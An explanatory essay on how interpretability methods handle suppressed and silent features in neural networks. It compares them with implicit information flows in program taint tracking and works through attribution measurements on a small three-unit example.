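# Suppression, inhibition and the information carried by features that do not fire

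## Units, features and the different meanings of suppression

A neural network consists of many simple parts, each of which takes in numbers from earlier parts and passes a number on. Most explanations of how a network reached an answer list the parts that were active and pushed towards that answer. But some parts, when active, push other parts down or lower the score of a possible answer. A part that stays at zero can also matter if its activity would have changed the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, have found both effects in language models and in image classifiers. The terms "inhibition", "suppression" and "negative" each have several meanings in the literature, some of which contradict each other.

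### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in a text it predicts the next token. For every position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum. It starts as the embedding of the token (a vector that the model learned for that token), and every layer then adds its output. Within a layer the attention heads usually add first, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds second:

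x_mid = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part in these equations adds to what came before, so a later part can remove earlier information only by adding the negative of that information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component, if we ignore a normalisation step that rescales the stream. An analyst can therefore work out how much a particular head raised or lowered the logit of "Mary".

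An attention head moves information from one position to another in two separable steps. It computes weights that determine how much it draws from the current position and each earlier one. It also multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, which determines what it writes into the stream at the current position. A softmax produces the weights, so none of them is negative. If a head lowers a token's logit, the minus sign must therefore come from what the head writes.

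An MLP neuron works at a single position. It multiplies the stream by its input weights to get one number, the pre-activation z, and passes z through an activation function. It then adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The textbook activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which discards the size of negative inputs. Both z = −0.1 and z = −50 give exactly 0, so in either case the neuron adds nothing to the stream.

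Many recent models use gated neurons instead. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, such a neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies two readings of the stream:

activation = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. If x_gate is large and x_in is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. Negative activations carry information in these models. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that flipping the sign of the negative activations in a selected 2% of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.50 to 2277. Flipping these values did more damage than deleting them.

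### Why most features are at zero

Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions representing different concepts then have to overlap, so a readout of one concept also picks up some of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at a time. For example, two concepts can share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. A linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. A readout with a ReLU sets the other concept's values to zero and recovers both almost perfectly as they become rare.

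A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It takes an activation vector h from the model, computes a much longer vector z, and rebuilds h from it:

z = ReLU(U h + b),  ĥ = D z + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the activity in z. The penalty makes most entries zero. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than h has dimensions could reconstruct h in infinitely many ways, and nothing would favour one that people can interpret. Researchers hypothesise that any one passage of text involves few concepts, so a description with few active features should be closer to the concepts the model uses.

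A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP block and has to produce that block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs on the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets the price of activity. The attraction is that influence between features becomes a simple product. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one equals the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, times a weight that does not. With SAEs the corresponding path runs through the MLP's own nonlinearity, and both factors change from one input to the next.

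Most features are inactive at any given token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built transcoders with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their replacement models, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position. Some features never fire at all. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 34 million features, built for another Claude model, in which roughly 12 million features were live.

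A unit is any single part with an activation value, whether a neuron or a feature. Which units count as silent also depends on which of the two we examine. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron, if each gated neuron is counted as two features, one for each sign of its activation. Such features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. Yet in one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B, they fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so a feature can be zero while its matching neuron is active.

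### Ablation, patching and attribution graphs

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see how the model's behaviour changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value. Substituting the average removes only the part of the output that varies between inputs.

Activation patching takes an activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If patching an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark.

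An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits, usually with extra nodes for reconstruction error. Each edge's value is the activation of its source times the weight to its target. Analysts prune the weakest edges to make the graph readable, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

These tools respond very differently to a unit at zero, and a standard attribution graph leaves it out altogether.

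### Four situations behind one word

In the strict sense, inhibition means that more activity in one unit causes less activity in another. In looser use, the word covers four situations that require different evidence.

A *suppressor* is an active component that lowers another unit's activation or an output score. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a simple one that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a name that occurs twice in the prompt. Because it is active, a method that tracks active components and keeps the signs of their effects can find it.

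A *suppressed unit* is at or near zero because a suppressor reduces its activation. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another unit may be on because something else is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an *encoded absence* and say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. In their opening example, a classifier has stronger evidence for "Irish setter" when the picture contains no snout of another breed. The simplest such neuron has a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus some source of positive input. Without the positive input, the neuron would be off whether or not the concept was there.

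Finally, an *idle unit* is at zero, nothing relevant is holding it there, and its being at zero makes no difference to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature in the language model GPT-2 Small that seems to fire on Polish surnames. That feature would be idle on a recipe for tomato soup.

One unit can move between these situations from input to input. A neuron that helps to identify a setter when no spaniel is in view becomes a suppressed unit when a spaniel's snout drives it to zero. On a single run, a suppressed unit looks exactly like an idle one, because both have activation 0 and contribute 0 to everything downstream. The difference is that the suppressed unit would fire if the suppressor were removed. Its zero mattered to the answer only if that firing would also change the output. This needs a separate test, since a network may well suppress units that would have made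 no difference.

### What a minus sign refers to

A negative weight between two units is not enough for inhibition, because the effect also depends on the source's activation and the target's other inputs. Suppose the weight is −2. If the source is at 0, it contributes 0 and does not inhibit the target on this input. If the source is at 3, it contributes −6. A ReLU target whose other inputs add up to 10 then drops from 10 to 4. If the other inputs add up to 5, the target drops from 5 to 0 and is now a suppressed unit. If they add up to −1, the target was already at 0 and stays there. If the source is a gated neuron with activation −3, the same negative weight *raises* the target's pre-activation by 6.

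Shi and colleagues give a related caution about the product formula for transcoders. The formula assumes that the later feature is already active and leaves out its threshold, so it cannot show that one feature made another fire. By the same reasoning, it cannot show that one feature switched another off.

"Negative" can describe a weight, an activation, a contribution to a logit, or an effect on a task score, and the four signs need not agree. Suppose the right continuation of a prompt is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John", and a gated neuron's output vector points towards "John", so that its weight to that logit is positive. If the neuron's activation on this prompt is −2, its contribution to the "John" logit is negative. The usual score for such a task is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, so the neuron's effect on the score is positive. The sign of the output weight is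 also partly a convention, because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the x_in weights and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. They instead compare the x_in weights with the output vector. They call a neuron that detects a direction and writes roughly its opposite a depletion neuron, and in the 12 models they studied, the later layers lean towards depletion.

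Heimersheim and Nanda use "negative components" to mean attention heads that consistently hurt performance on a task, so that disrupting them improves the score. The label describes a head's effect on the score, which depends on which answer the analyst counts as correct. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a component can make "Mary" more probable either by raising the logit for "Mary" or by lowering the logits for competing answers, and the probability alone is not enough to tell which happened.

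The sign of an ablation result also causes confusion. If removing a feature lowers a later one, the removed feature had been raising it, which is excitation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated 120 features, one at a time, in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and recorded how later features changed. Of 52,116 significant effects, 80.1% were decreases. Kendiukhov labels these decreases "inhibitory" and puts "inhibitory dominance" in the subtitle, but interprets them to mean that later features depend on the ablated ones, which fits excitation better. The candidates for inhibition are the remaining fifth of effects, where the later feature rose.

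### Informative zeros and idle ones

Care with signs clears up most of these confusions for active units, but not for silent ones, because a zero has no sign. Hesse and colleagues point out that a ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so in activations recorded after it, a concept that inhibits a neuron looks the same as one that simply fails to activate it. Ameisen and colleagues list the problem among the limitations of their attribution graphs, which rest on the assumption that only active features take part in producing an answer. Their own "can't answer" features break that assumption. Nobody can inspect the silent features one by one, because there are tens of millions of them on every prompt, and nearly all of them presumably play no part in the answer.

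The problem of telling an informative zero from an idle one arises in ordinary computer programs as well as in neural networks. In a program, information can reach a variable through which branch ran rather than through a copied value, which is called an implicit flow.

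## A program whose output depends on a branch it did not take

Implicit flows are a concern in computer security because they can let a program leak a secret without copying it. The standard examples are a few lines long and easy to check by hand, and they show why it is hard to trace influence by watching only what a program does.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning (1977) designed a compiler check that rejects a program before it runs if confidential data could influence a result that is supposed to be public. To design it, they had to define how information can pass from one variable to another.

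An explicit flow from x to y comes from an operation that passes x's value, or something computed from it, to y, and that runs whatever x's value is. The assignment y := x + 1 is an example. An implicit flow from x to y arises when a statement writes something to y, but x determines whether that statement runs at all. Denning and Denning give this example, in which x is either 0 or 1:

y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

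If x is 0, the program runs the second assignment and y ends at 0. If x is 1, the program skips that assignment and y stays at 1. Either way y ends up equal to x, although no statement copies x into y. When x is 1, the only assignment that runs is y := 1, which does not mention x and comes before the test, so anyone who read only the executed assignments would conclude that y is a constant.

### Tracking marks through a run

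Dynamic taint tracking is a common way to follow information through a running program. The tracker attaches marks, called taints, to chosen inputs and copies them from the operands of each operation to its result. *Dytan*, by Clause, Li and Orso, gives an example in which the inputs a and b carry different marks. The product a · 2 carries a's mark, b + 1 carries b's mark, and their sum carries both. If a phone app's location data is marked, the tracker can raise an alarm when marked data is about to leave the phone.

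Basic trackers follow only explicit flows. According to Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues in *Explicit Secrecy*, these tools miss some leaks in exchange for being light enough for practical use, and languages such as Perl and Ruby have them built in. On Denning and Denning's example, a basic tracker finds nothing in either run because the program assigns only constants to y.

An obvious improvement is to mark every variable the program writes inside a branch whose condition is marked. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, call this the standard rule for control flow. Many trackers implement it with a stack. They push the condition's mark when the program enters the branch, add the top mark to everything the program writes, and pop it where the branches rejoin.

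The rule works for the run with x = 0, in which y now receives x's mark. It has no effect on the run with x = 1, because the program writes nothing inside the branch. Clause and colleagues discuss a function with the same structure and note that this flow is hard to identify by observing the execution, since the variable gets its value before the test and keeps it.

Still, y carries the mark in one of the two runs, so a tester who tried both inputs would notice the flow. With a second conditional, trying both inputs no longer reveals it.

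### A value that escapes the marks in both runs

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, study the following program, in which x is private and carries a mark:

y = true
z = true
if x then y = false
if y then z = false

The table follows both runs under the standard rule.

| Statement | Run with x = true | Run with x = false |
|---|---|---|
| y = true, z = true | both true, no marks | both true, no marks |
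| if x then y = false | assignment runs; y is false and carries the mark | program skips it; y stays true, no mark |
| if y then z = false | program skips it; z stays true, no mark | assignment runs; z is false, no mark |
| Final z | true, no mark | false, no mark |

The final z equals x and is unmarked in both runs, so the tracker reports z as public even though anyone who reads it learns the secret.

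The path from x to z has two steps, x to y and y to z, and the tracker misses one of them in each run. When x is true, the tracker records the step from x to y. But y is then false, so the program skips the assignment to z, and the tracker has no rule for skipped assignments. When x is false, the program does assign to z, but the condition y has no mark because the program skipped the assignment to y. Either omission is enough to hide z's dependence on x, and more test runs do not help because x has only two values.

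Austin and Flanagan call y *partially leaked*, meaning that it contains private information but has the private label in only some of the possible runs. They call z *totally leaked*.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to examine both branches, whichever one runs, as Denning and Denning's compile-time check does. For every conditional, the check requires that information be allowed to flow from the condition to each variable that either branch assigns. In the program above, y must therefore be private because x is, and z must be private because y is. A version that declares z public fails the check. Denning and Denning prove that their check certifies only secure programs.

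The cost is that it also rejects some secure ones. An exact check is impossible, because it would have to decide cases such as "if f(x) halts then y := 0", and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary computation halts. So the check asks which flows the text specifies, not which flows can occur. Consider a policy that forbids only flows from z to y, and this program:

if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z

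The assignment can never run, since x cannot be both zero and nonzero, but the check still rejects the program. Austin and Flanagan add that much later work relied on type-based analyses, which do not apply to JavaScript, whose variables have no fixed types.

A hybrid remedy, as Bello and Bonelli describe it, keeps the tracker but also has it mark each variable that a skipped branch would have written. In the run with x = false, y would be marked even though its value had not changed, and z would inherit that mark. In the run with x = true, z would be marked because the program skipped a branch on the marked y. This requires an analysis of the skipped code, and some marks will be spurious. For example, a variable that is already true gets marked even if the skipped branch would only have set it to true.

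The *no-sensitive-upgrade check* avoids analysing the skipped code by halting the program when a statement under a private condition is about to write to a public variable. Austin and Flanagan trace the rule to Zdancewic's 2002 dissertation and named it in their own earlier work. In the program above, the run with x = true halts at y = false, while the run with x = false finishes and returns false with a public label. This counts as secure under termination-insensitive non-interference, which guarantees that private inputs make no difference to public outputs among runs that finish. An observer who notices that the program stopped still learns that x was true, and Austin and Flanagan acknowledge that a bit can leak this way.

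The check also stops harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan give a function that sets y to true, sets it to false if x is true, then sets it to true again and returns it. The function would always return true, but the check stops it whenever x is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the check terminates a program even if the variable in question is never used again.

Austin and Flanagan's own *permissive-upgrade* strategy delays the halt by giving y a third label, "partially leaked", and letting the program continue until it uses y in a sensitive operation, such as the test of a conditional. Their harmless function now finishes on both inputs, and they prove that the strategy never halts a run that the stricter check would have let finish. The four-line program still halts when x is true, but one conditional later, at "if y". To let it finish, a programmer has to label y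 private with an instruction inserted just before that test. The instruction works because it executes in both runs, including the one in which y had a public label. Austin and Flanagan also describe a version that inserts these instructions automatically wherever a run would have halted. The program has no security guarantee while this version is still inserting them.

These remedies are all meant to catch every dependence, but people who use taint tracking for debugging often complain that the standard rule for control flow marks far too much. Hough and Bell cite Penumbra, a tool that identifies the inputs relevant to a program's failure. When it tracked control flow, it marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. The same rule fails to mark z in the four-line program, so it can mark nearly everything and still miss a real dependence.

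Hough and Bell use a function that copies text and turns plus signs into spaces to show how the excess arises. On the input "Hello+World", the new space should carry the plus sign's mark, and every other character should carry only its own. But one case in the function can raise an error and exit early, so the branches formally rejoin only at the function's exit. The plus sign's mark therefore stays on the stack, and each letter of "World" also receives it. Hough and Bell's alternative ends a branch's influence sooner, and it had the best combined score for missed and false marks on 43 of 48 tests.

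Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2010), in *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses*, instead trace only strict control dependences, where the outcome of a branch reveals an exact value. Suppose a program sets an output to 1 inside a branch. An output of 1 reveals the secret if the condition was secret == 1000, but shows only that the secret is larger than 1000 if the condition was secret > 1000. Tracing every control dependence slowed their test programs by 294%, compared with 76% for tracing only the strict ones. But this approach also leaves z unmarked in the four-line program, because it adds a mark only when a branch runs.

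Hough and Bell attribute the difficulty to the fact that control flow depends partly on code that did not execute, while marks that spread through data flow depend only on what happened in a run.

### The same pattern in three units

The four-line program has a close counterpart in a three-unit network. Denning and Denning, Austin and Flanagan, and Hough and Bell write only about programs, so the comparison with networks rests on definitions and arithmetic, not on a published finding.

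Let k be 1 if the name in a question is known and 0 if it is not. Let r be a unit that favours refusing to answer, and a one that favours answering:

r = ReLU(1 − 2k)

a = ReLU(1 − 2r)

The constant 1 in each line is a bias, an input that is always present. It turns the unit on unless something else turns it off. The biases correspond to "y = true" and "z = true" in the program, and the terms −2k and −2r correspond to the two conditional assignments. So r is on by default, k suppresses r, and r suppresses a.

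| | k | r before ReLU | r | a before ReLU | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Known name | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows a = k, so the network answers exactly when the name is known, just as z always equals x. A known name raises a only by turning off the unit that suppresses a, an effect called disinhibition. Known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress "can't answer" features in a similar way, on a larger scale.

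Suppose an analyst draws a graph for each run and includes only the active units. For a known name, the active units are k and a. The only connection from k goes to r, which is at zero and therefore left out. As a result, k appears to lead nowhere, and a appears to be on because of its bias alone. For an unknown name, r is the only active unit. If the analyst also keeps a because it is the output, the graph shows an inhibitory edge from r to a, but no edge from k to r, because k is inactive. As with x and z, the path has two steps, and each run is missing at least one of them. Neither graph connects k to a, and combining them doesn't help because the edge from k to r is missing from both.

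### Where the comparison breaks down

A computer does not execute a branch that the program skips, so the run contains no trace of it. But a network computes a unit's value even when that value is zero, and passes it on. For a known name, the network adds r's bias of 1 to k's contribution of −2, and the ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0. The network passes this 0 to a, which computes 1 − 2 · 0 = 1. Anyone who records these numbers can reconstruct the dependence. Without k's contribution, r would have been 1, and a would have been ReLU(1 − 2) = 0. Most networks run the same additions and multiplications on every input, so they have no skipped code. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since they run only a few selected blocks for each token.

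So the link between k and a is visible in the network itself, but it disappears when the analyst discards the zeros, as in the graphs of active units.

It also disappears when the analyst describes the network by its local slopes, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in a unit. For a known name, lowering k from 1 to 0.9 moves r's input from −1 to −0.8, so r stays at 0 and a stays at 1. For an unknown name, raising k from 0 to 0.1 lowers r from 1 to 0.8. This raises a's input from −1 to −0.6, so a stays at 0. The slope of a with respect to k is zero in both runs, even though moving k from 0 to 1 switches a from off to on. Attribution scores based on slopes therefore miss this effect.

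A program either runs a branch or skips it, but suppression comes in degrees. If k were 0.3, r would be 0.4 and a would be 0.2, so all three units would be active and a graph would show the whole path. The path drops out of the graph only when one unit suppresses another completely. An analyst who relies on active units will therefore tend to find the weaker cases of suppression and miss the strongest ones.

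The remedies carry over fairly well, with the same drawbacks. A taint tracker that treated the ReLU as one operation would mark a in both runs, because r is computed from k even when r is 0. In a real network, it would run into the same over-marking problem and mark almost everything, since nearly every unit receives some contribution from nearly every unit before it. With tens of millions of features, an analyst can either drop the zeros and lose some real dependences, or keep them and get a graph that connects everything to everything.

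Reading the weights is like Denning and Denning's compile-time check. The two weights of −2 are the same in every run, so an analyst who reads them finds both steps. But weights, like program text, also specify influences that never occur on realistic inputs.

Non-interference, the security property behind Austin and Flanagan's work, suggests another approach because it is defined over two runs. It holds if the public output stays the same when only the private input changes. The corresponding experiment on the network is to set k to 0 in the known-name run and check whether a changes. It falls from 1 to 0, which the experimenter can observe without looking at r.

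### How much information a silence carries

Bao and colleagues' comparison of == and > shows that branch outcomes differ in how much they reveal. In information theory, an outcome with probability p reveals −log₂ p bits, so one with probability one half reveals 1 bit, and rarer outcomes reveal more.

Suppose the secret in the example is a whole number from 0 to 65,535, with all values equally likely. If the condition is secret == 1000, running the branch reveals all 16 bits of the secret, and skipping it reveals about 0.00002 bits. If the condition is secret > 1000, running the branch reveals only 0.022 bits, because most secrets meet the condition, and skipping it reveals 6.03 bits. A rule that ignores both outcomes of the second condition is right when the branch runs, but it misses the information revealed when the program skips a branch it usually takes.

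The same formula applies to a unit that either fires or stays silent:

| How often the unit fires | Bits carried by silence | Bits carried by firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.0145 | 6.64 |
| 90% of the time | 3.32 | 0.15 |

Silence is expected from the unit that fires 1% of the time, so observing it adds almost no information. For the unit that fires 90% of the time, a single silence carries about 20 times as much information as a single firing. Silence is far more common in the unit that fires less often, but weighting each event by its frequency does not change the comparison much. Silence then accounts for about 18% of the average information from that unit and about 71% from the unit that fires more often.

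This explains why leaving out silent features is usually a reasonable default. If 100 of a dictionary's 30 million features fire at a given token, and all features fire equally often and independently, each firing carries 18.2 bits and each silence about 0.000005. The silences together carry about 144 bits, against 1,820 for the 100 firings. Real features differ widely in how often they fire and are not independent, so these totals are only a rough guide.

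The average hides exceptions, though, because a feature's silence carries more information in contexts where the feature was likely to fire. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of all text but on 90% of questions about a named person. Its silence on one of those questions carries 3.32 bits, while its silence on a soup recipe carries almost none, although the activation is 0 in both cases. We can't tell from the number of bits whether any later unit responds to the silence, but we can use it to narrow the search to features that are normally on in the kind of prompt under study.

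## Which measurements detect a silent unit: tests on a three-unit network

The three-unit network from the comparison with programs is small enough to test measurements on by hand. Its equations are r = ReLU(1 − 2k) and a = ReLU(1 − 2r). For a known name, k = 1, r = 0 and a = 1. From the equations, we know that a is on because k turned off r, which would otherwise have turned off a. A measurement of importance should therefore assign nonzero importance to both k and r. Several common measurements assign zero to one of them, and the simplest assigns zero to both.

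### Four measurements on the known-name run

The simplest score multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit:

score(u) = u · ∂a/∂u

The gradient is the local slope of a with respect to u. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the unit adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks, then shows where it fails.

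The other three measurements give the unit a new value u′ and record what happens to the output:

effect(u) = a(with u set to u′) − a

Zero ablation sets u′ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average, and activation patching sets it to the unit's value in another run. Suppose we average over equal numbers of known and unknown names, so k and r both average 0.5. The other run uses an unknown name, so k = 0 and r = 1.

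| Measurement | Result for k | Result for r |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 · 0 = 0 | 0 · (−2) = 0 |
| Zero ablation | a falls from 1 to 0 | no change |
| Mean ablation | no change | a falls from 1 to 0 |
| Patching from the unknown-name run | a falls from 1 to 0 | a falls from 1 to 0 |

Activation times gradient gives 0 in both columns. For k, the gradient is 0 because r is fully suppressed. For r, the gradient is −2, but the activation is 0.

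The slope alone would correctly pick out r, since raising r to 0.1 would lower a to 0.8. But it would also pick out every idle feature that could affect the answer if it fired, because the slope doesn't measure how close a feature was to firing. For example, a feature for Polish surnames may well have a nonzero slope on a question about a basketball player.

On the known-name prompt, zero ablation detects k but not r, because r is already 0. It does detect r when the name is unknown, since changing r from 1 to 0 then raises a from 0 to 1. An analyst who uses only zero ablation can therefore learn what r does from prompts on which it fires, without learning that its silence mattered on the known-name prompt.

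Mean ablation gives the opposite result. Setting r to 0.5 gives a = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so r appears essential. Setting k to 0.5 still gives r = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, because half of k's usual strength is enough to keep r off, so k appears irrelevant. Neither unit has the value 0.5 on any input, so mean ablation tests states that the network never produces.

Only patching from the unknown-name run finds both units, and it needs a second prompt that differs in the right way.

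### Attribution patching

Activation patching also needs a new run for every unit under test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, which is the computation that yields the gradients:

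estimate(u) = (u′ − u) · ∂a/∂u

Here u′ is again the unit's value in the other run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes this as a linear approximation of activation patching. The approximation assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to u′.

For r in the known-name run, the estimate is (1 − 0) · (−2) = −2. The true effect is −1, because a cannot fall below 0. The estimate is twice the true effect, but it still detects the silent unit. For k, the estimate is (0 − 1) · 0 = 0, although the true effect is also −1.

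The result depends on which run supplies the slope. Kramár and colleagues take it from the run that shows the behaviour under study, as in the calculation above. Nanda mostly patches values into the contrasting run and uses slopes from that run. For an unknown name, r = 1 and a's input is −1, so the slope of a with respect to r is 0. Attribution patching with slopes from this run therefore estimates both effects as 0. The true effects are +1 each, because setting k to 1 or r to 0 in this run would turn a on.

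Nanda attributes the error to saturation. A saturated unit has a slope near zero, so if a patch moves it out of that region, the linear approximation predicts no change where a real patch would produce a large one. Nanda is less concerned about overestimates, which occur when a unit saturates partway through the change. An analyst who checks the highest-ranked units with real patches will catch a false positive with one extra run but miss a false negative. In GPT-2 Small, on a task about choosing the right name, Nanda found that the approximation worked well for the outputs of single attention heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

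The estimate also depends on whether the analyst measures r before or after its ReLU. After the ReLU, r goes from 0 to 1 between the runs and the slope is −2, so the estimate is −2. Before the ReLU, the value goes from −1 to 1, but the slope at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Kramár and colleagues use the value after the activation function because the linear approximation is more accurate there, although real patching gives the same result either way.

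### Two kinds of false negatives and their fixes

Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common ways in which it misses important units. One is the flat region that hides k, which they saw mostly in attention, where a softmax turns match scores into weights. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, but a large change can move the weight to another position.

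Their fix is to compute this first step exactly. Queries and keys are the vectors from which a head calculates its match scores. For each one, they recompute the attention weights with its value from the other prompt, then multiply the change in the weights by the slope from there on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix does not cover k, which feeds a ReLU, but the same idea would work there. Computing r's change from 0 to 1 exactly and multiplying it by the slope of −2 gives −2 for k, which is too large but no longer zero.

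The other kind of miss happens when a unit's effects cancel. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and also excites a suppressor in a later layer, which lowers the output by 0.90, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the second path by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value, and the unit falls far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues propose *GradDrop* for this. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, then divides the sum of the absolute values by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the suppressor's layer in the example would give 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer would give 0, and the other ten estimates would be 0.01 each. The average is 1.10/11 = 0.10, which happens to match the true effect here. In general, the average only has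 to be large enough for the unit to be included in the list. Because the method averages absolute values, it does not show whether the unit raised or lowered the output.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. On one prompt pair about cities and countries, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect if another path cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so it does not fit the simple version of the explanation. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

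The combined method, AtP*, can still miss units. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to put an upper bound on the size of a missed effect. They patch random subsets of the lower-ranked units and compare the subsets that contain a given unit with those that do not. This check also covers silent units, because the patch gives them their values from the other prompt.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

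Sundararajan and colleagues begin with a requirement called sensitivity, which says that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get some credit. Gradients fail this requirement in their example of a one-unit network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient at the input is 0.

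Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the three-unit network, we start k at a baseline of 0 and raise it gradually to 1. Until k reaches 1/4, r holds a at 0. Between 1/4 and 1/2, a rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 4. At 1/2, r reaches 0, and nothing changes after that. The integral of this slope is 4 · 1/4 = 1, so k gets full credit, but all of it comes from values between 1/4 and 1/2, which k never takes in a real run.

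In practice, a computer evaluates the slope at a limited number of points. With 10 or 20 evenly spaced points, k's credit comes to 0.8, but with 4 points it is 0 because none of them lies strictly inside the sloped stretch. Integrated gradients satisfy *completeness*, meaning the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), here 1, so a shortfall in the sum reveals the error. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough and recommend adding more if the sum is off.

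The flat stretches contribute nothing here, but they may in larger networks. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) reports that in image classifiers, parts of the path where the output barely changes can contribute substantially to the attributions. With many inputs, the individual slopes can be large but cancel each other, so the output stays flat while each input still receives credit.

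DeepLIFT is a method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It replaces the slope by a ratio of two differences. It runs the network on a reference input, records every unit's value, and describes the actual run by how far each unit is from its reference value. With k = 0 as the reference:

| | Reference | Actual run | Difference |
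|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| r | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Under Shrikumar and colleagues' Rescale rule, the multiplier of a ReLU is the difference in its output divided by the difference in its input. The input to r changes by −2 and its output by −1, so its ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. Multiplying this by the weight of −2 gives a multiplier of −1 from k to r. The same calculation gives −1 from r to a. The product of these two multipliers is 1, so k's contribution is 1 · 1 = 1. The contribution of r is (−1) · (−1) = 1. Although r's activation is zero, it gets full credit because its activation is 1 in the reference. This credit is positive, whereas patching gave −1, because DeepLIFT goes from the reference to the actual run and patching went the other way.

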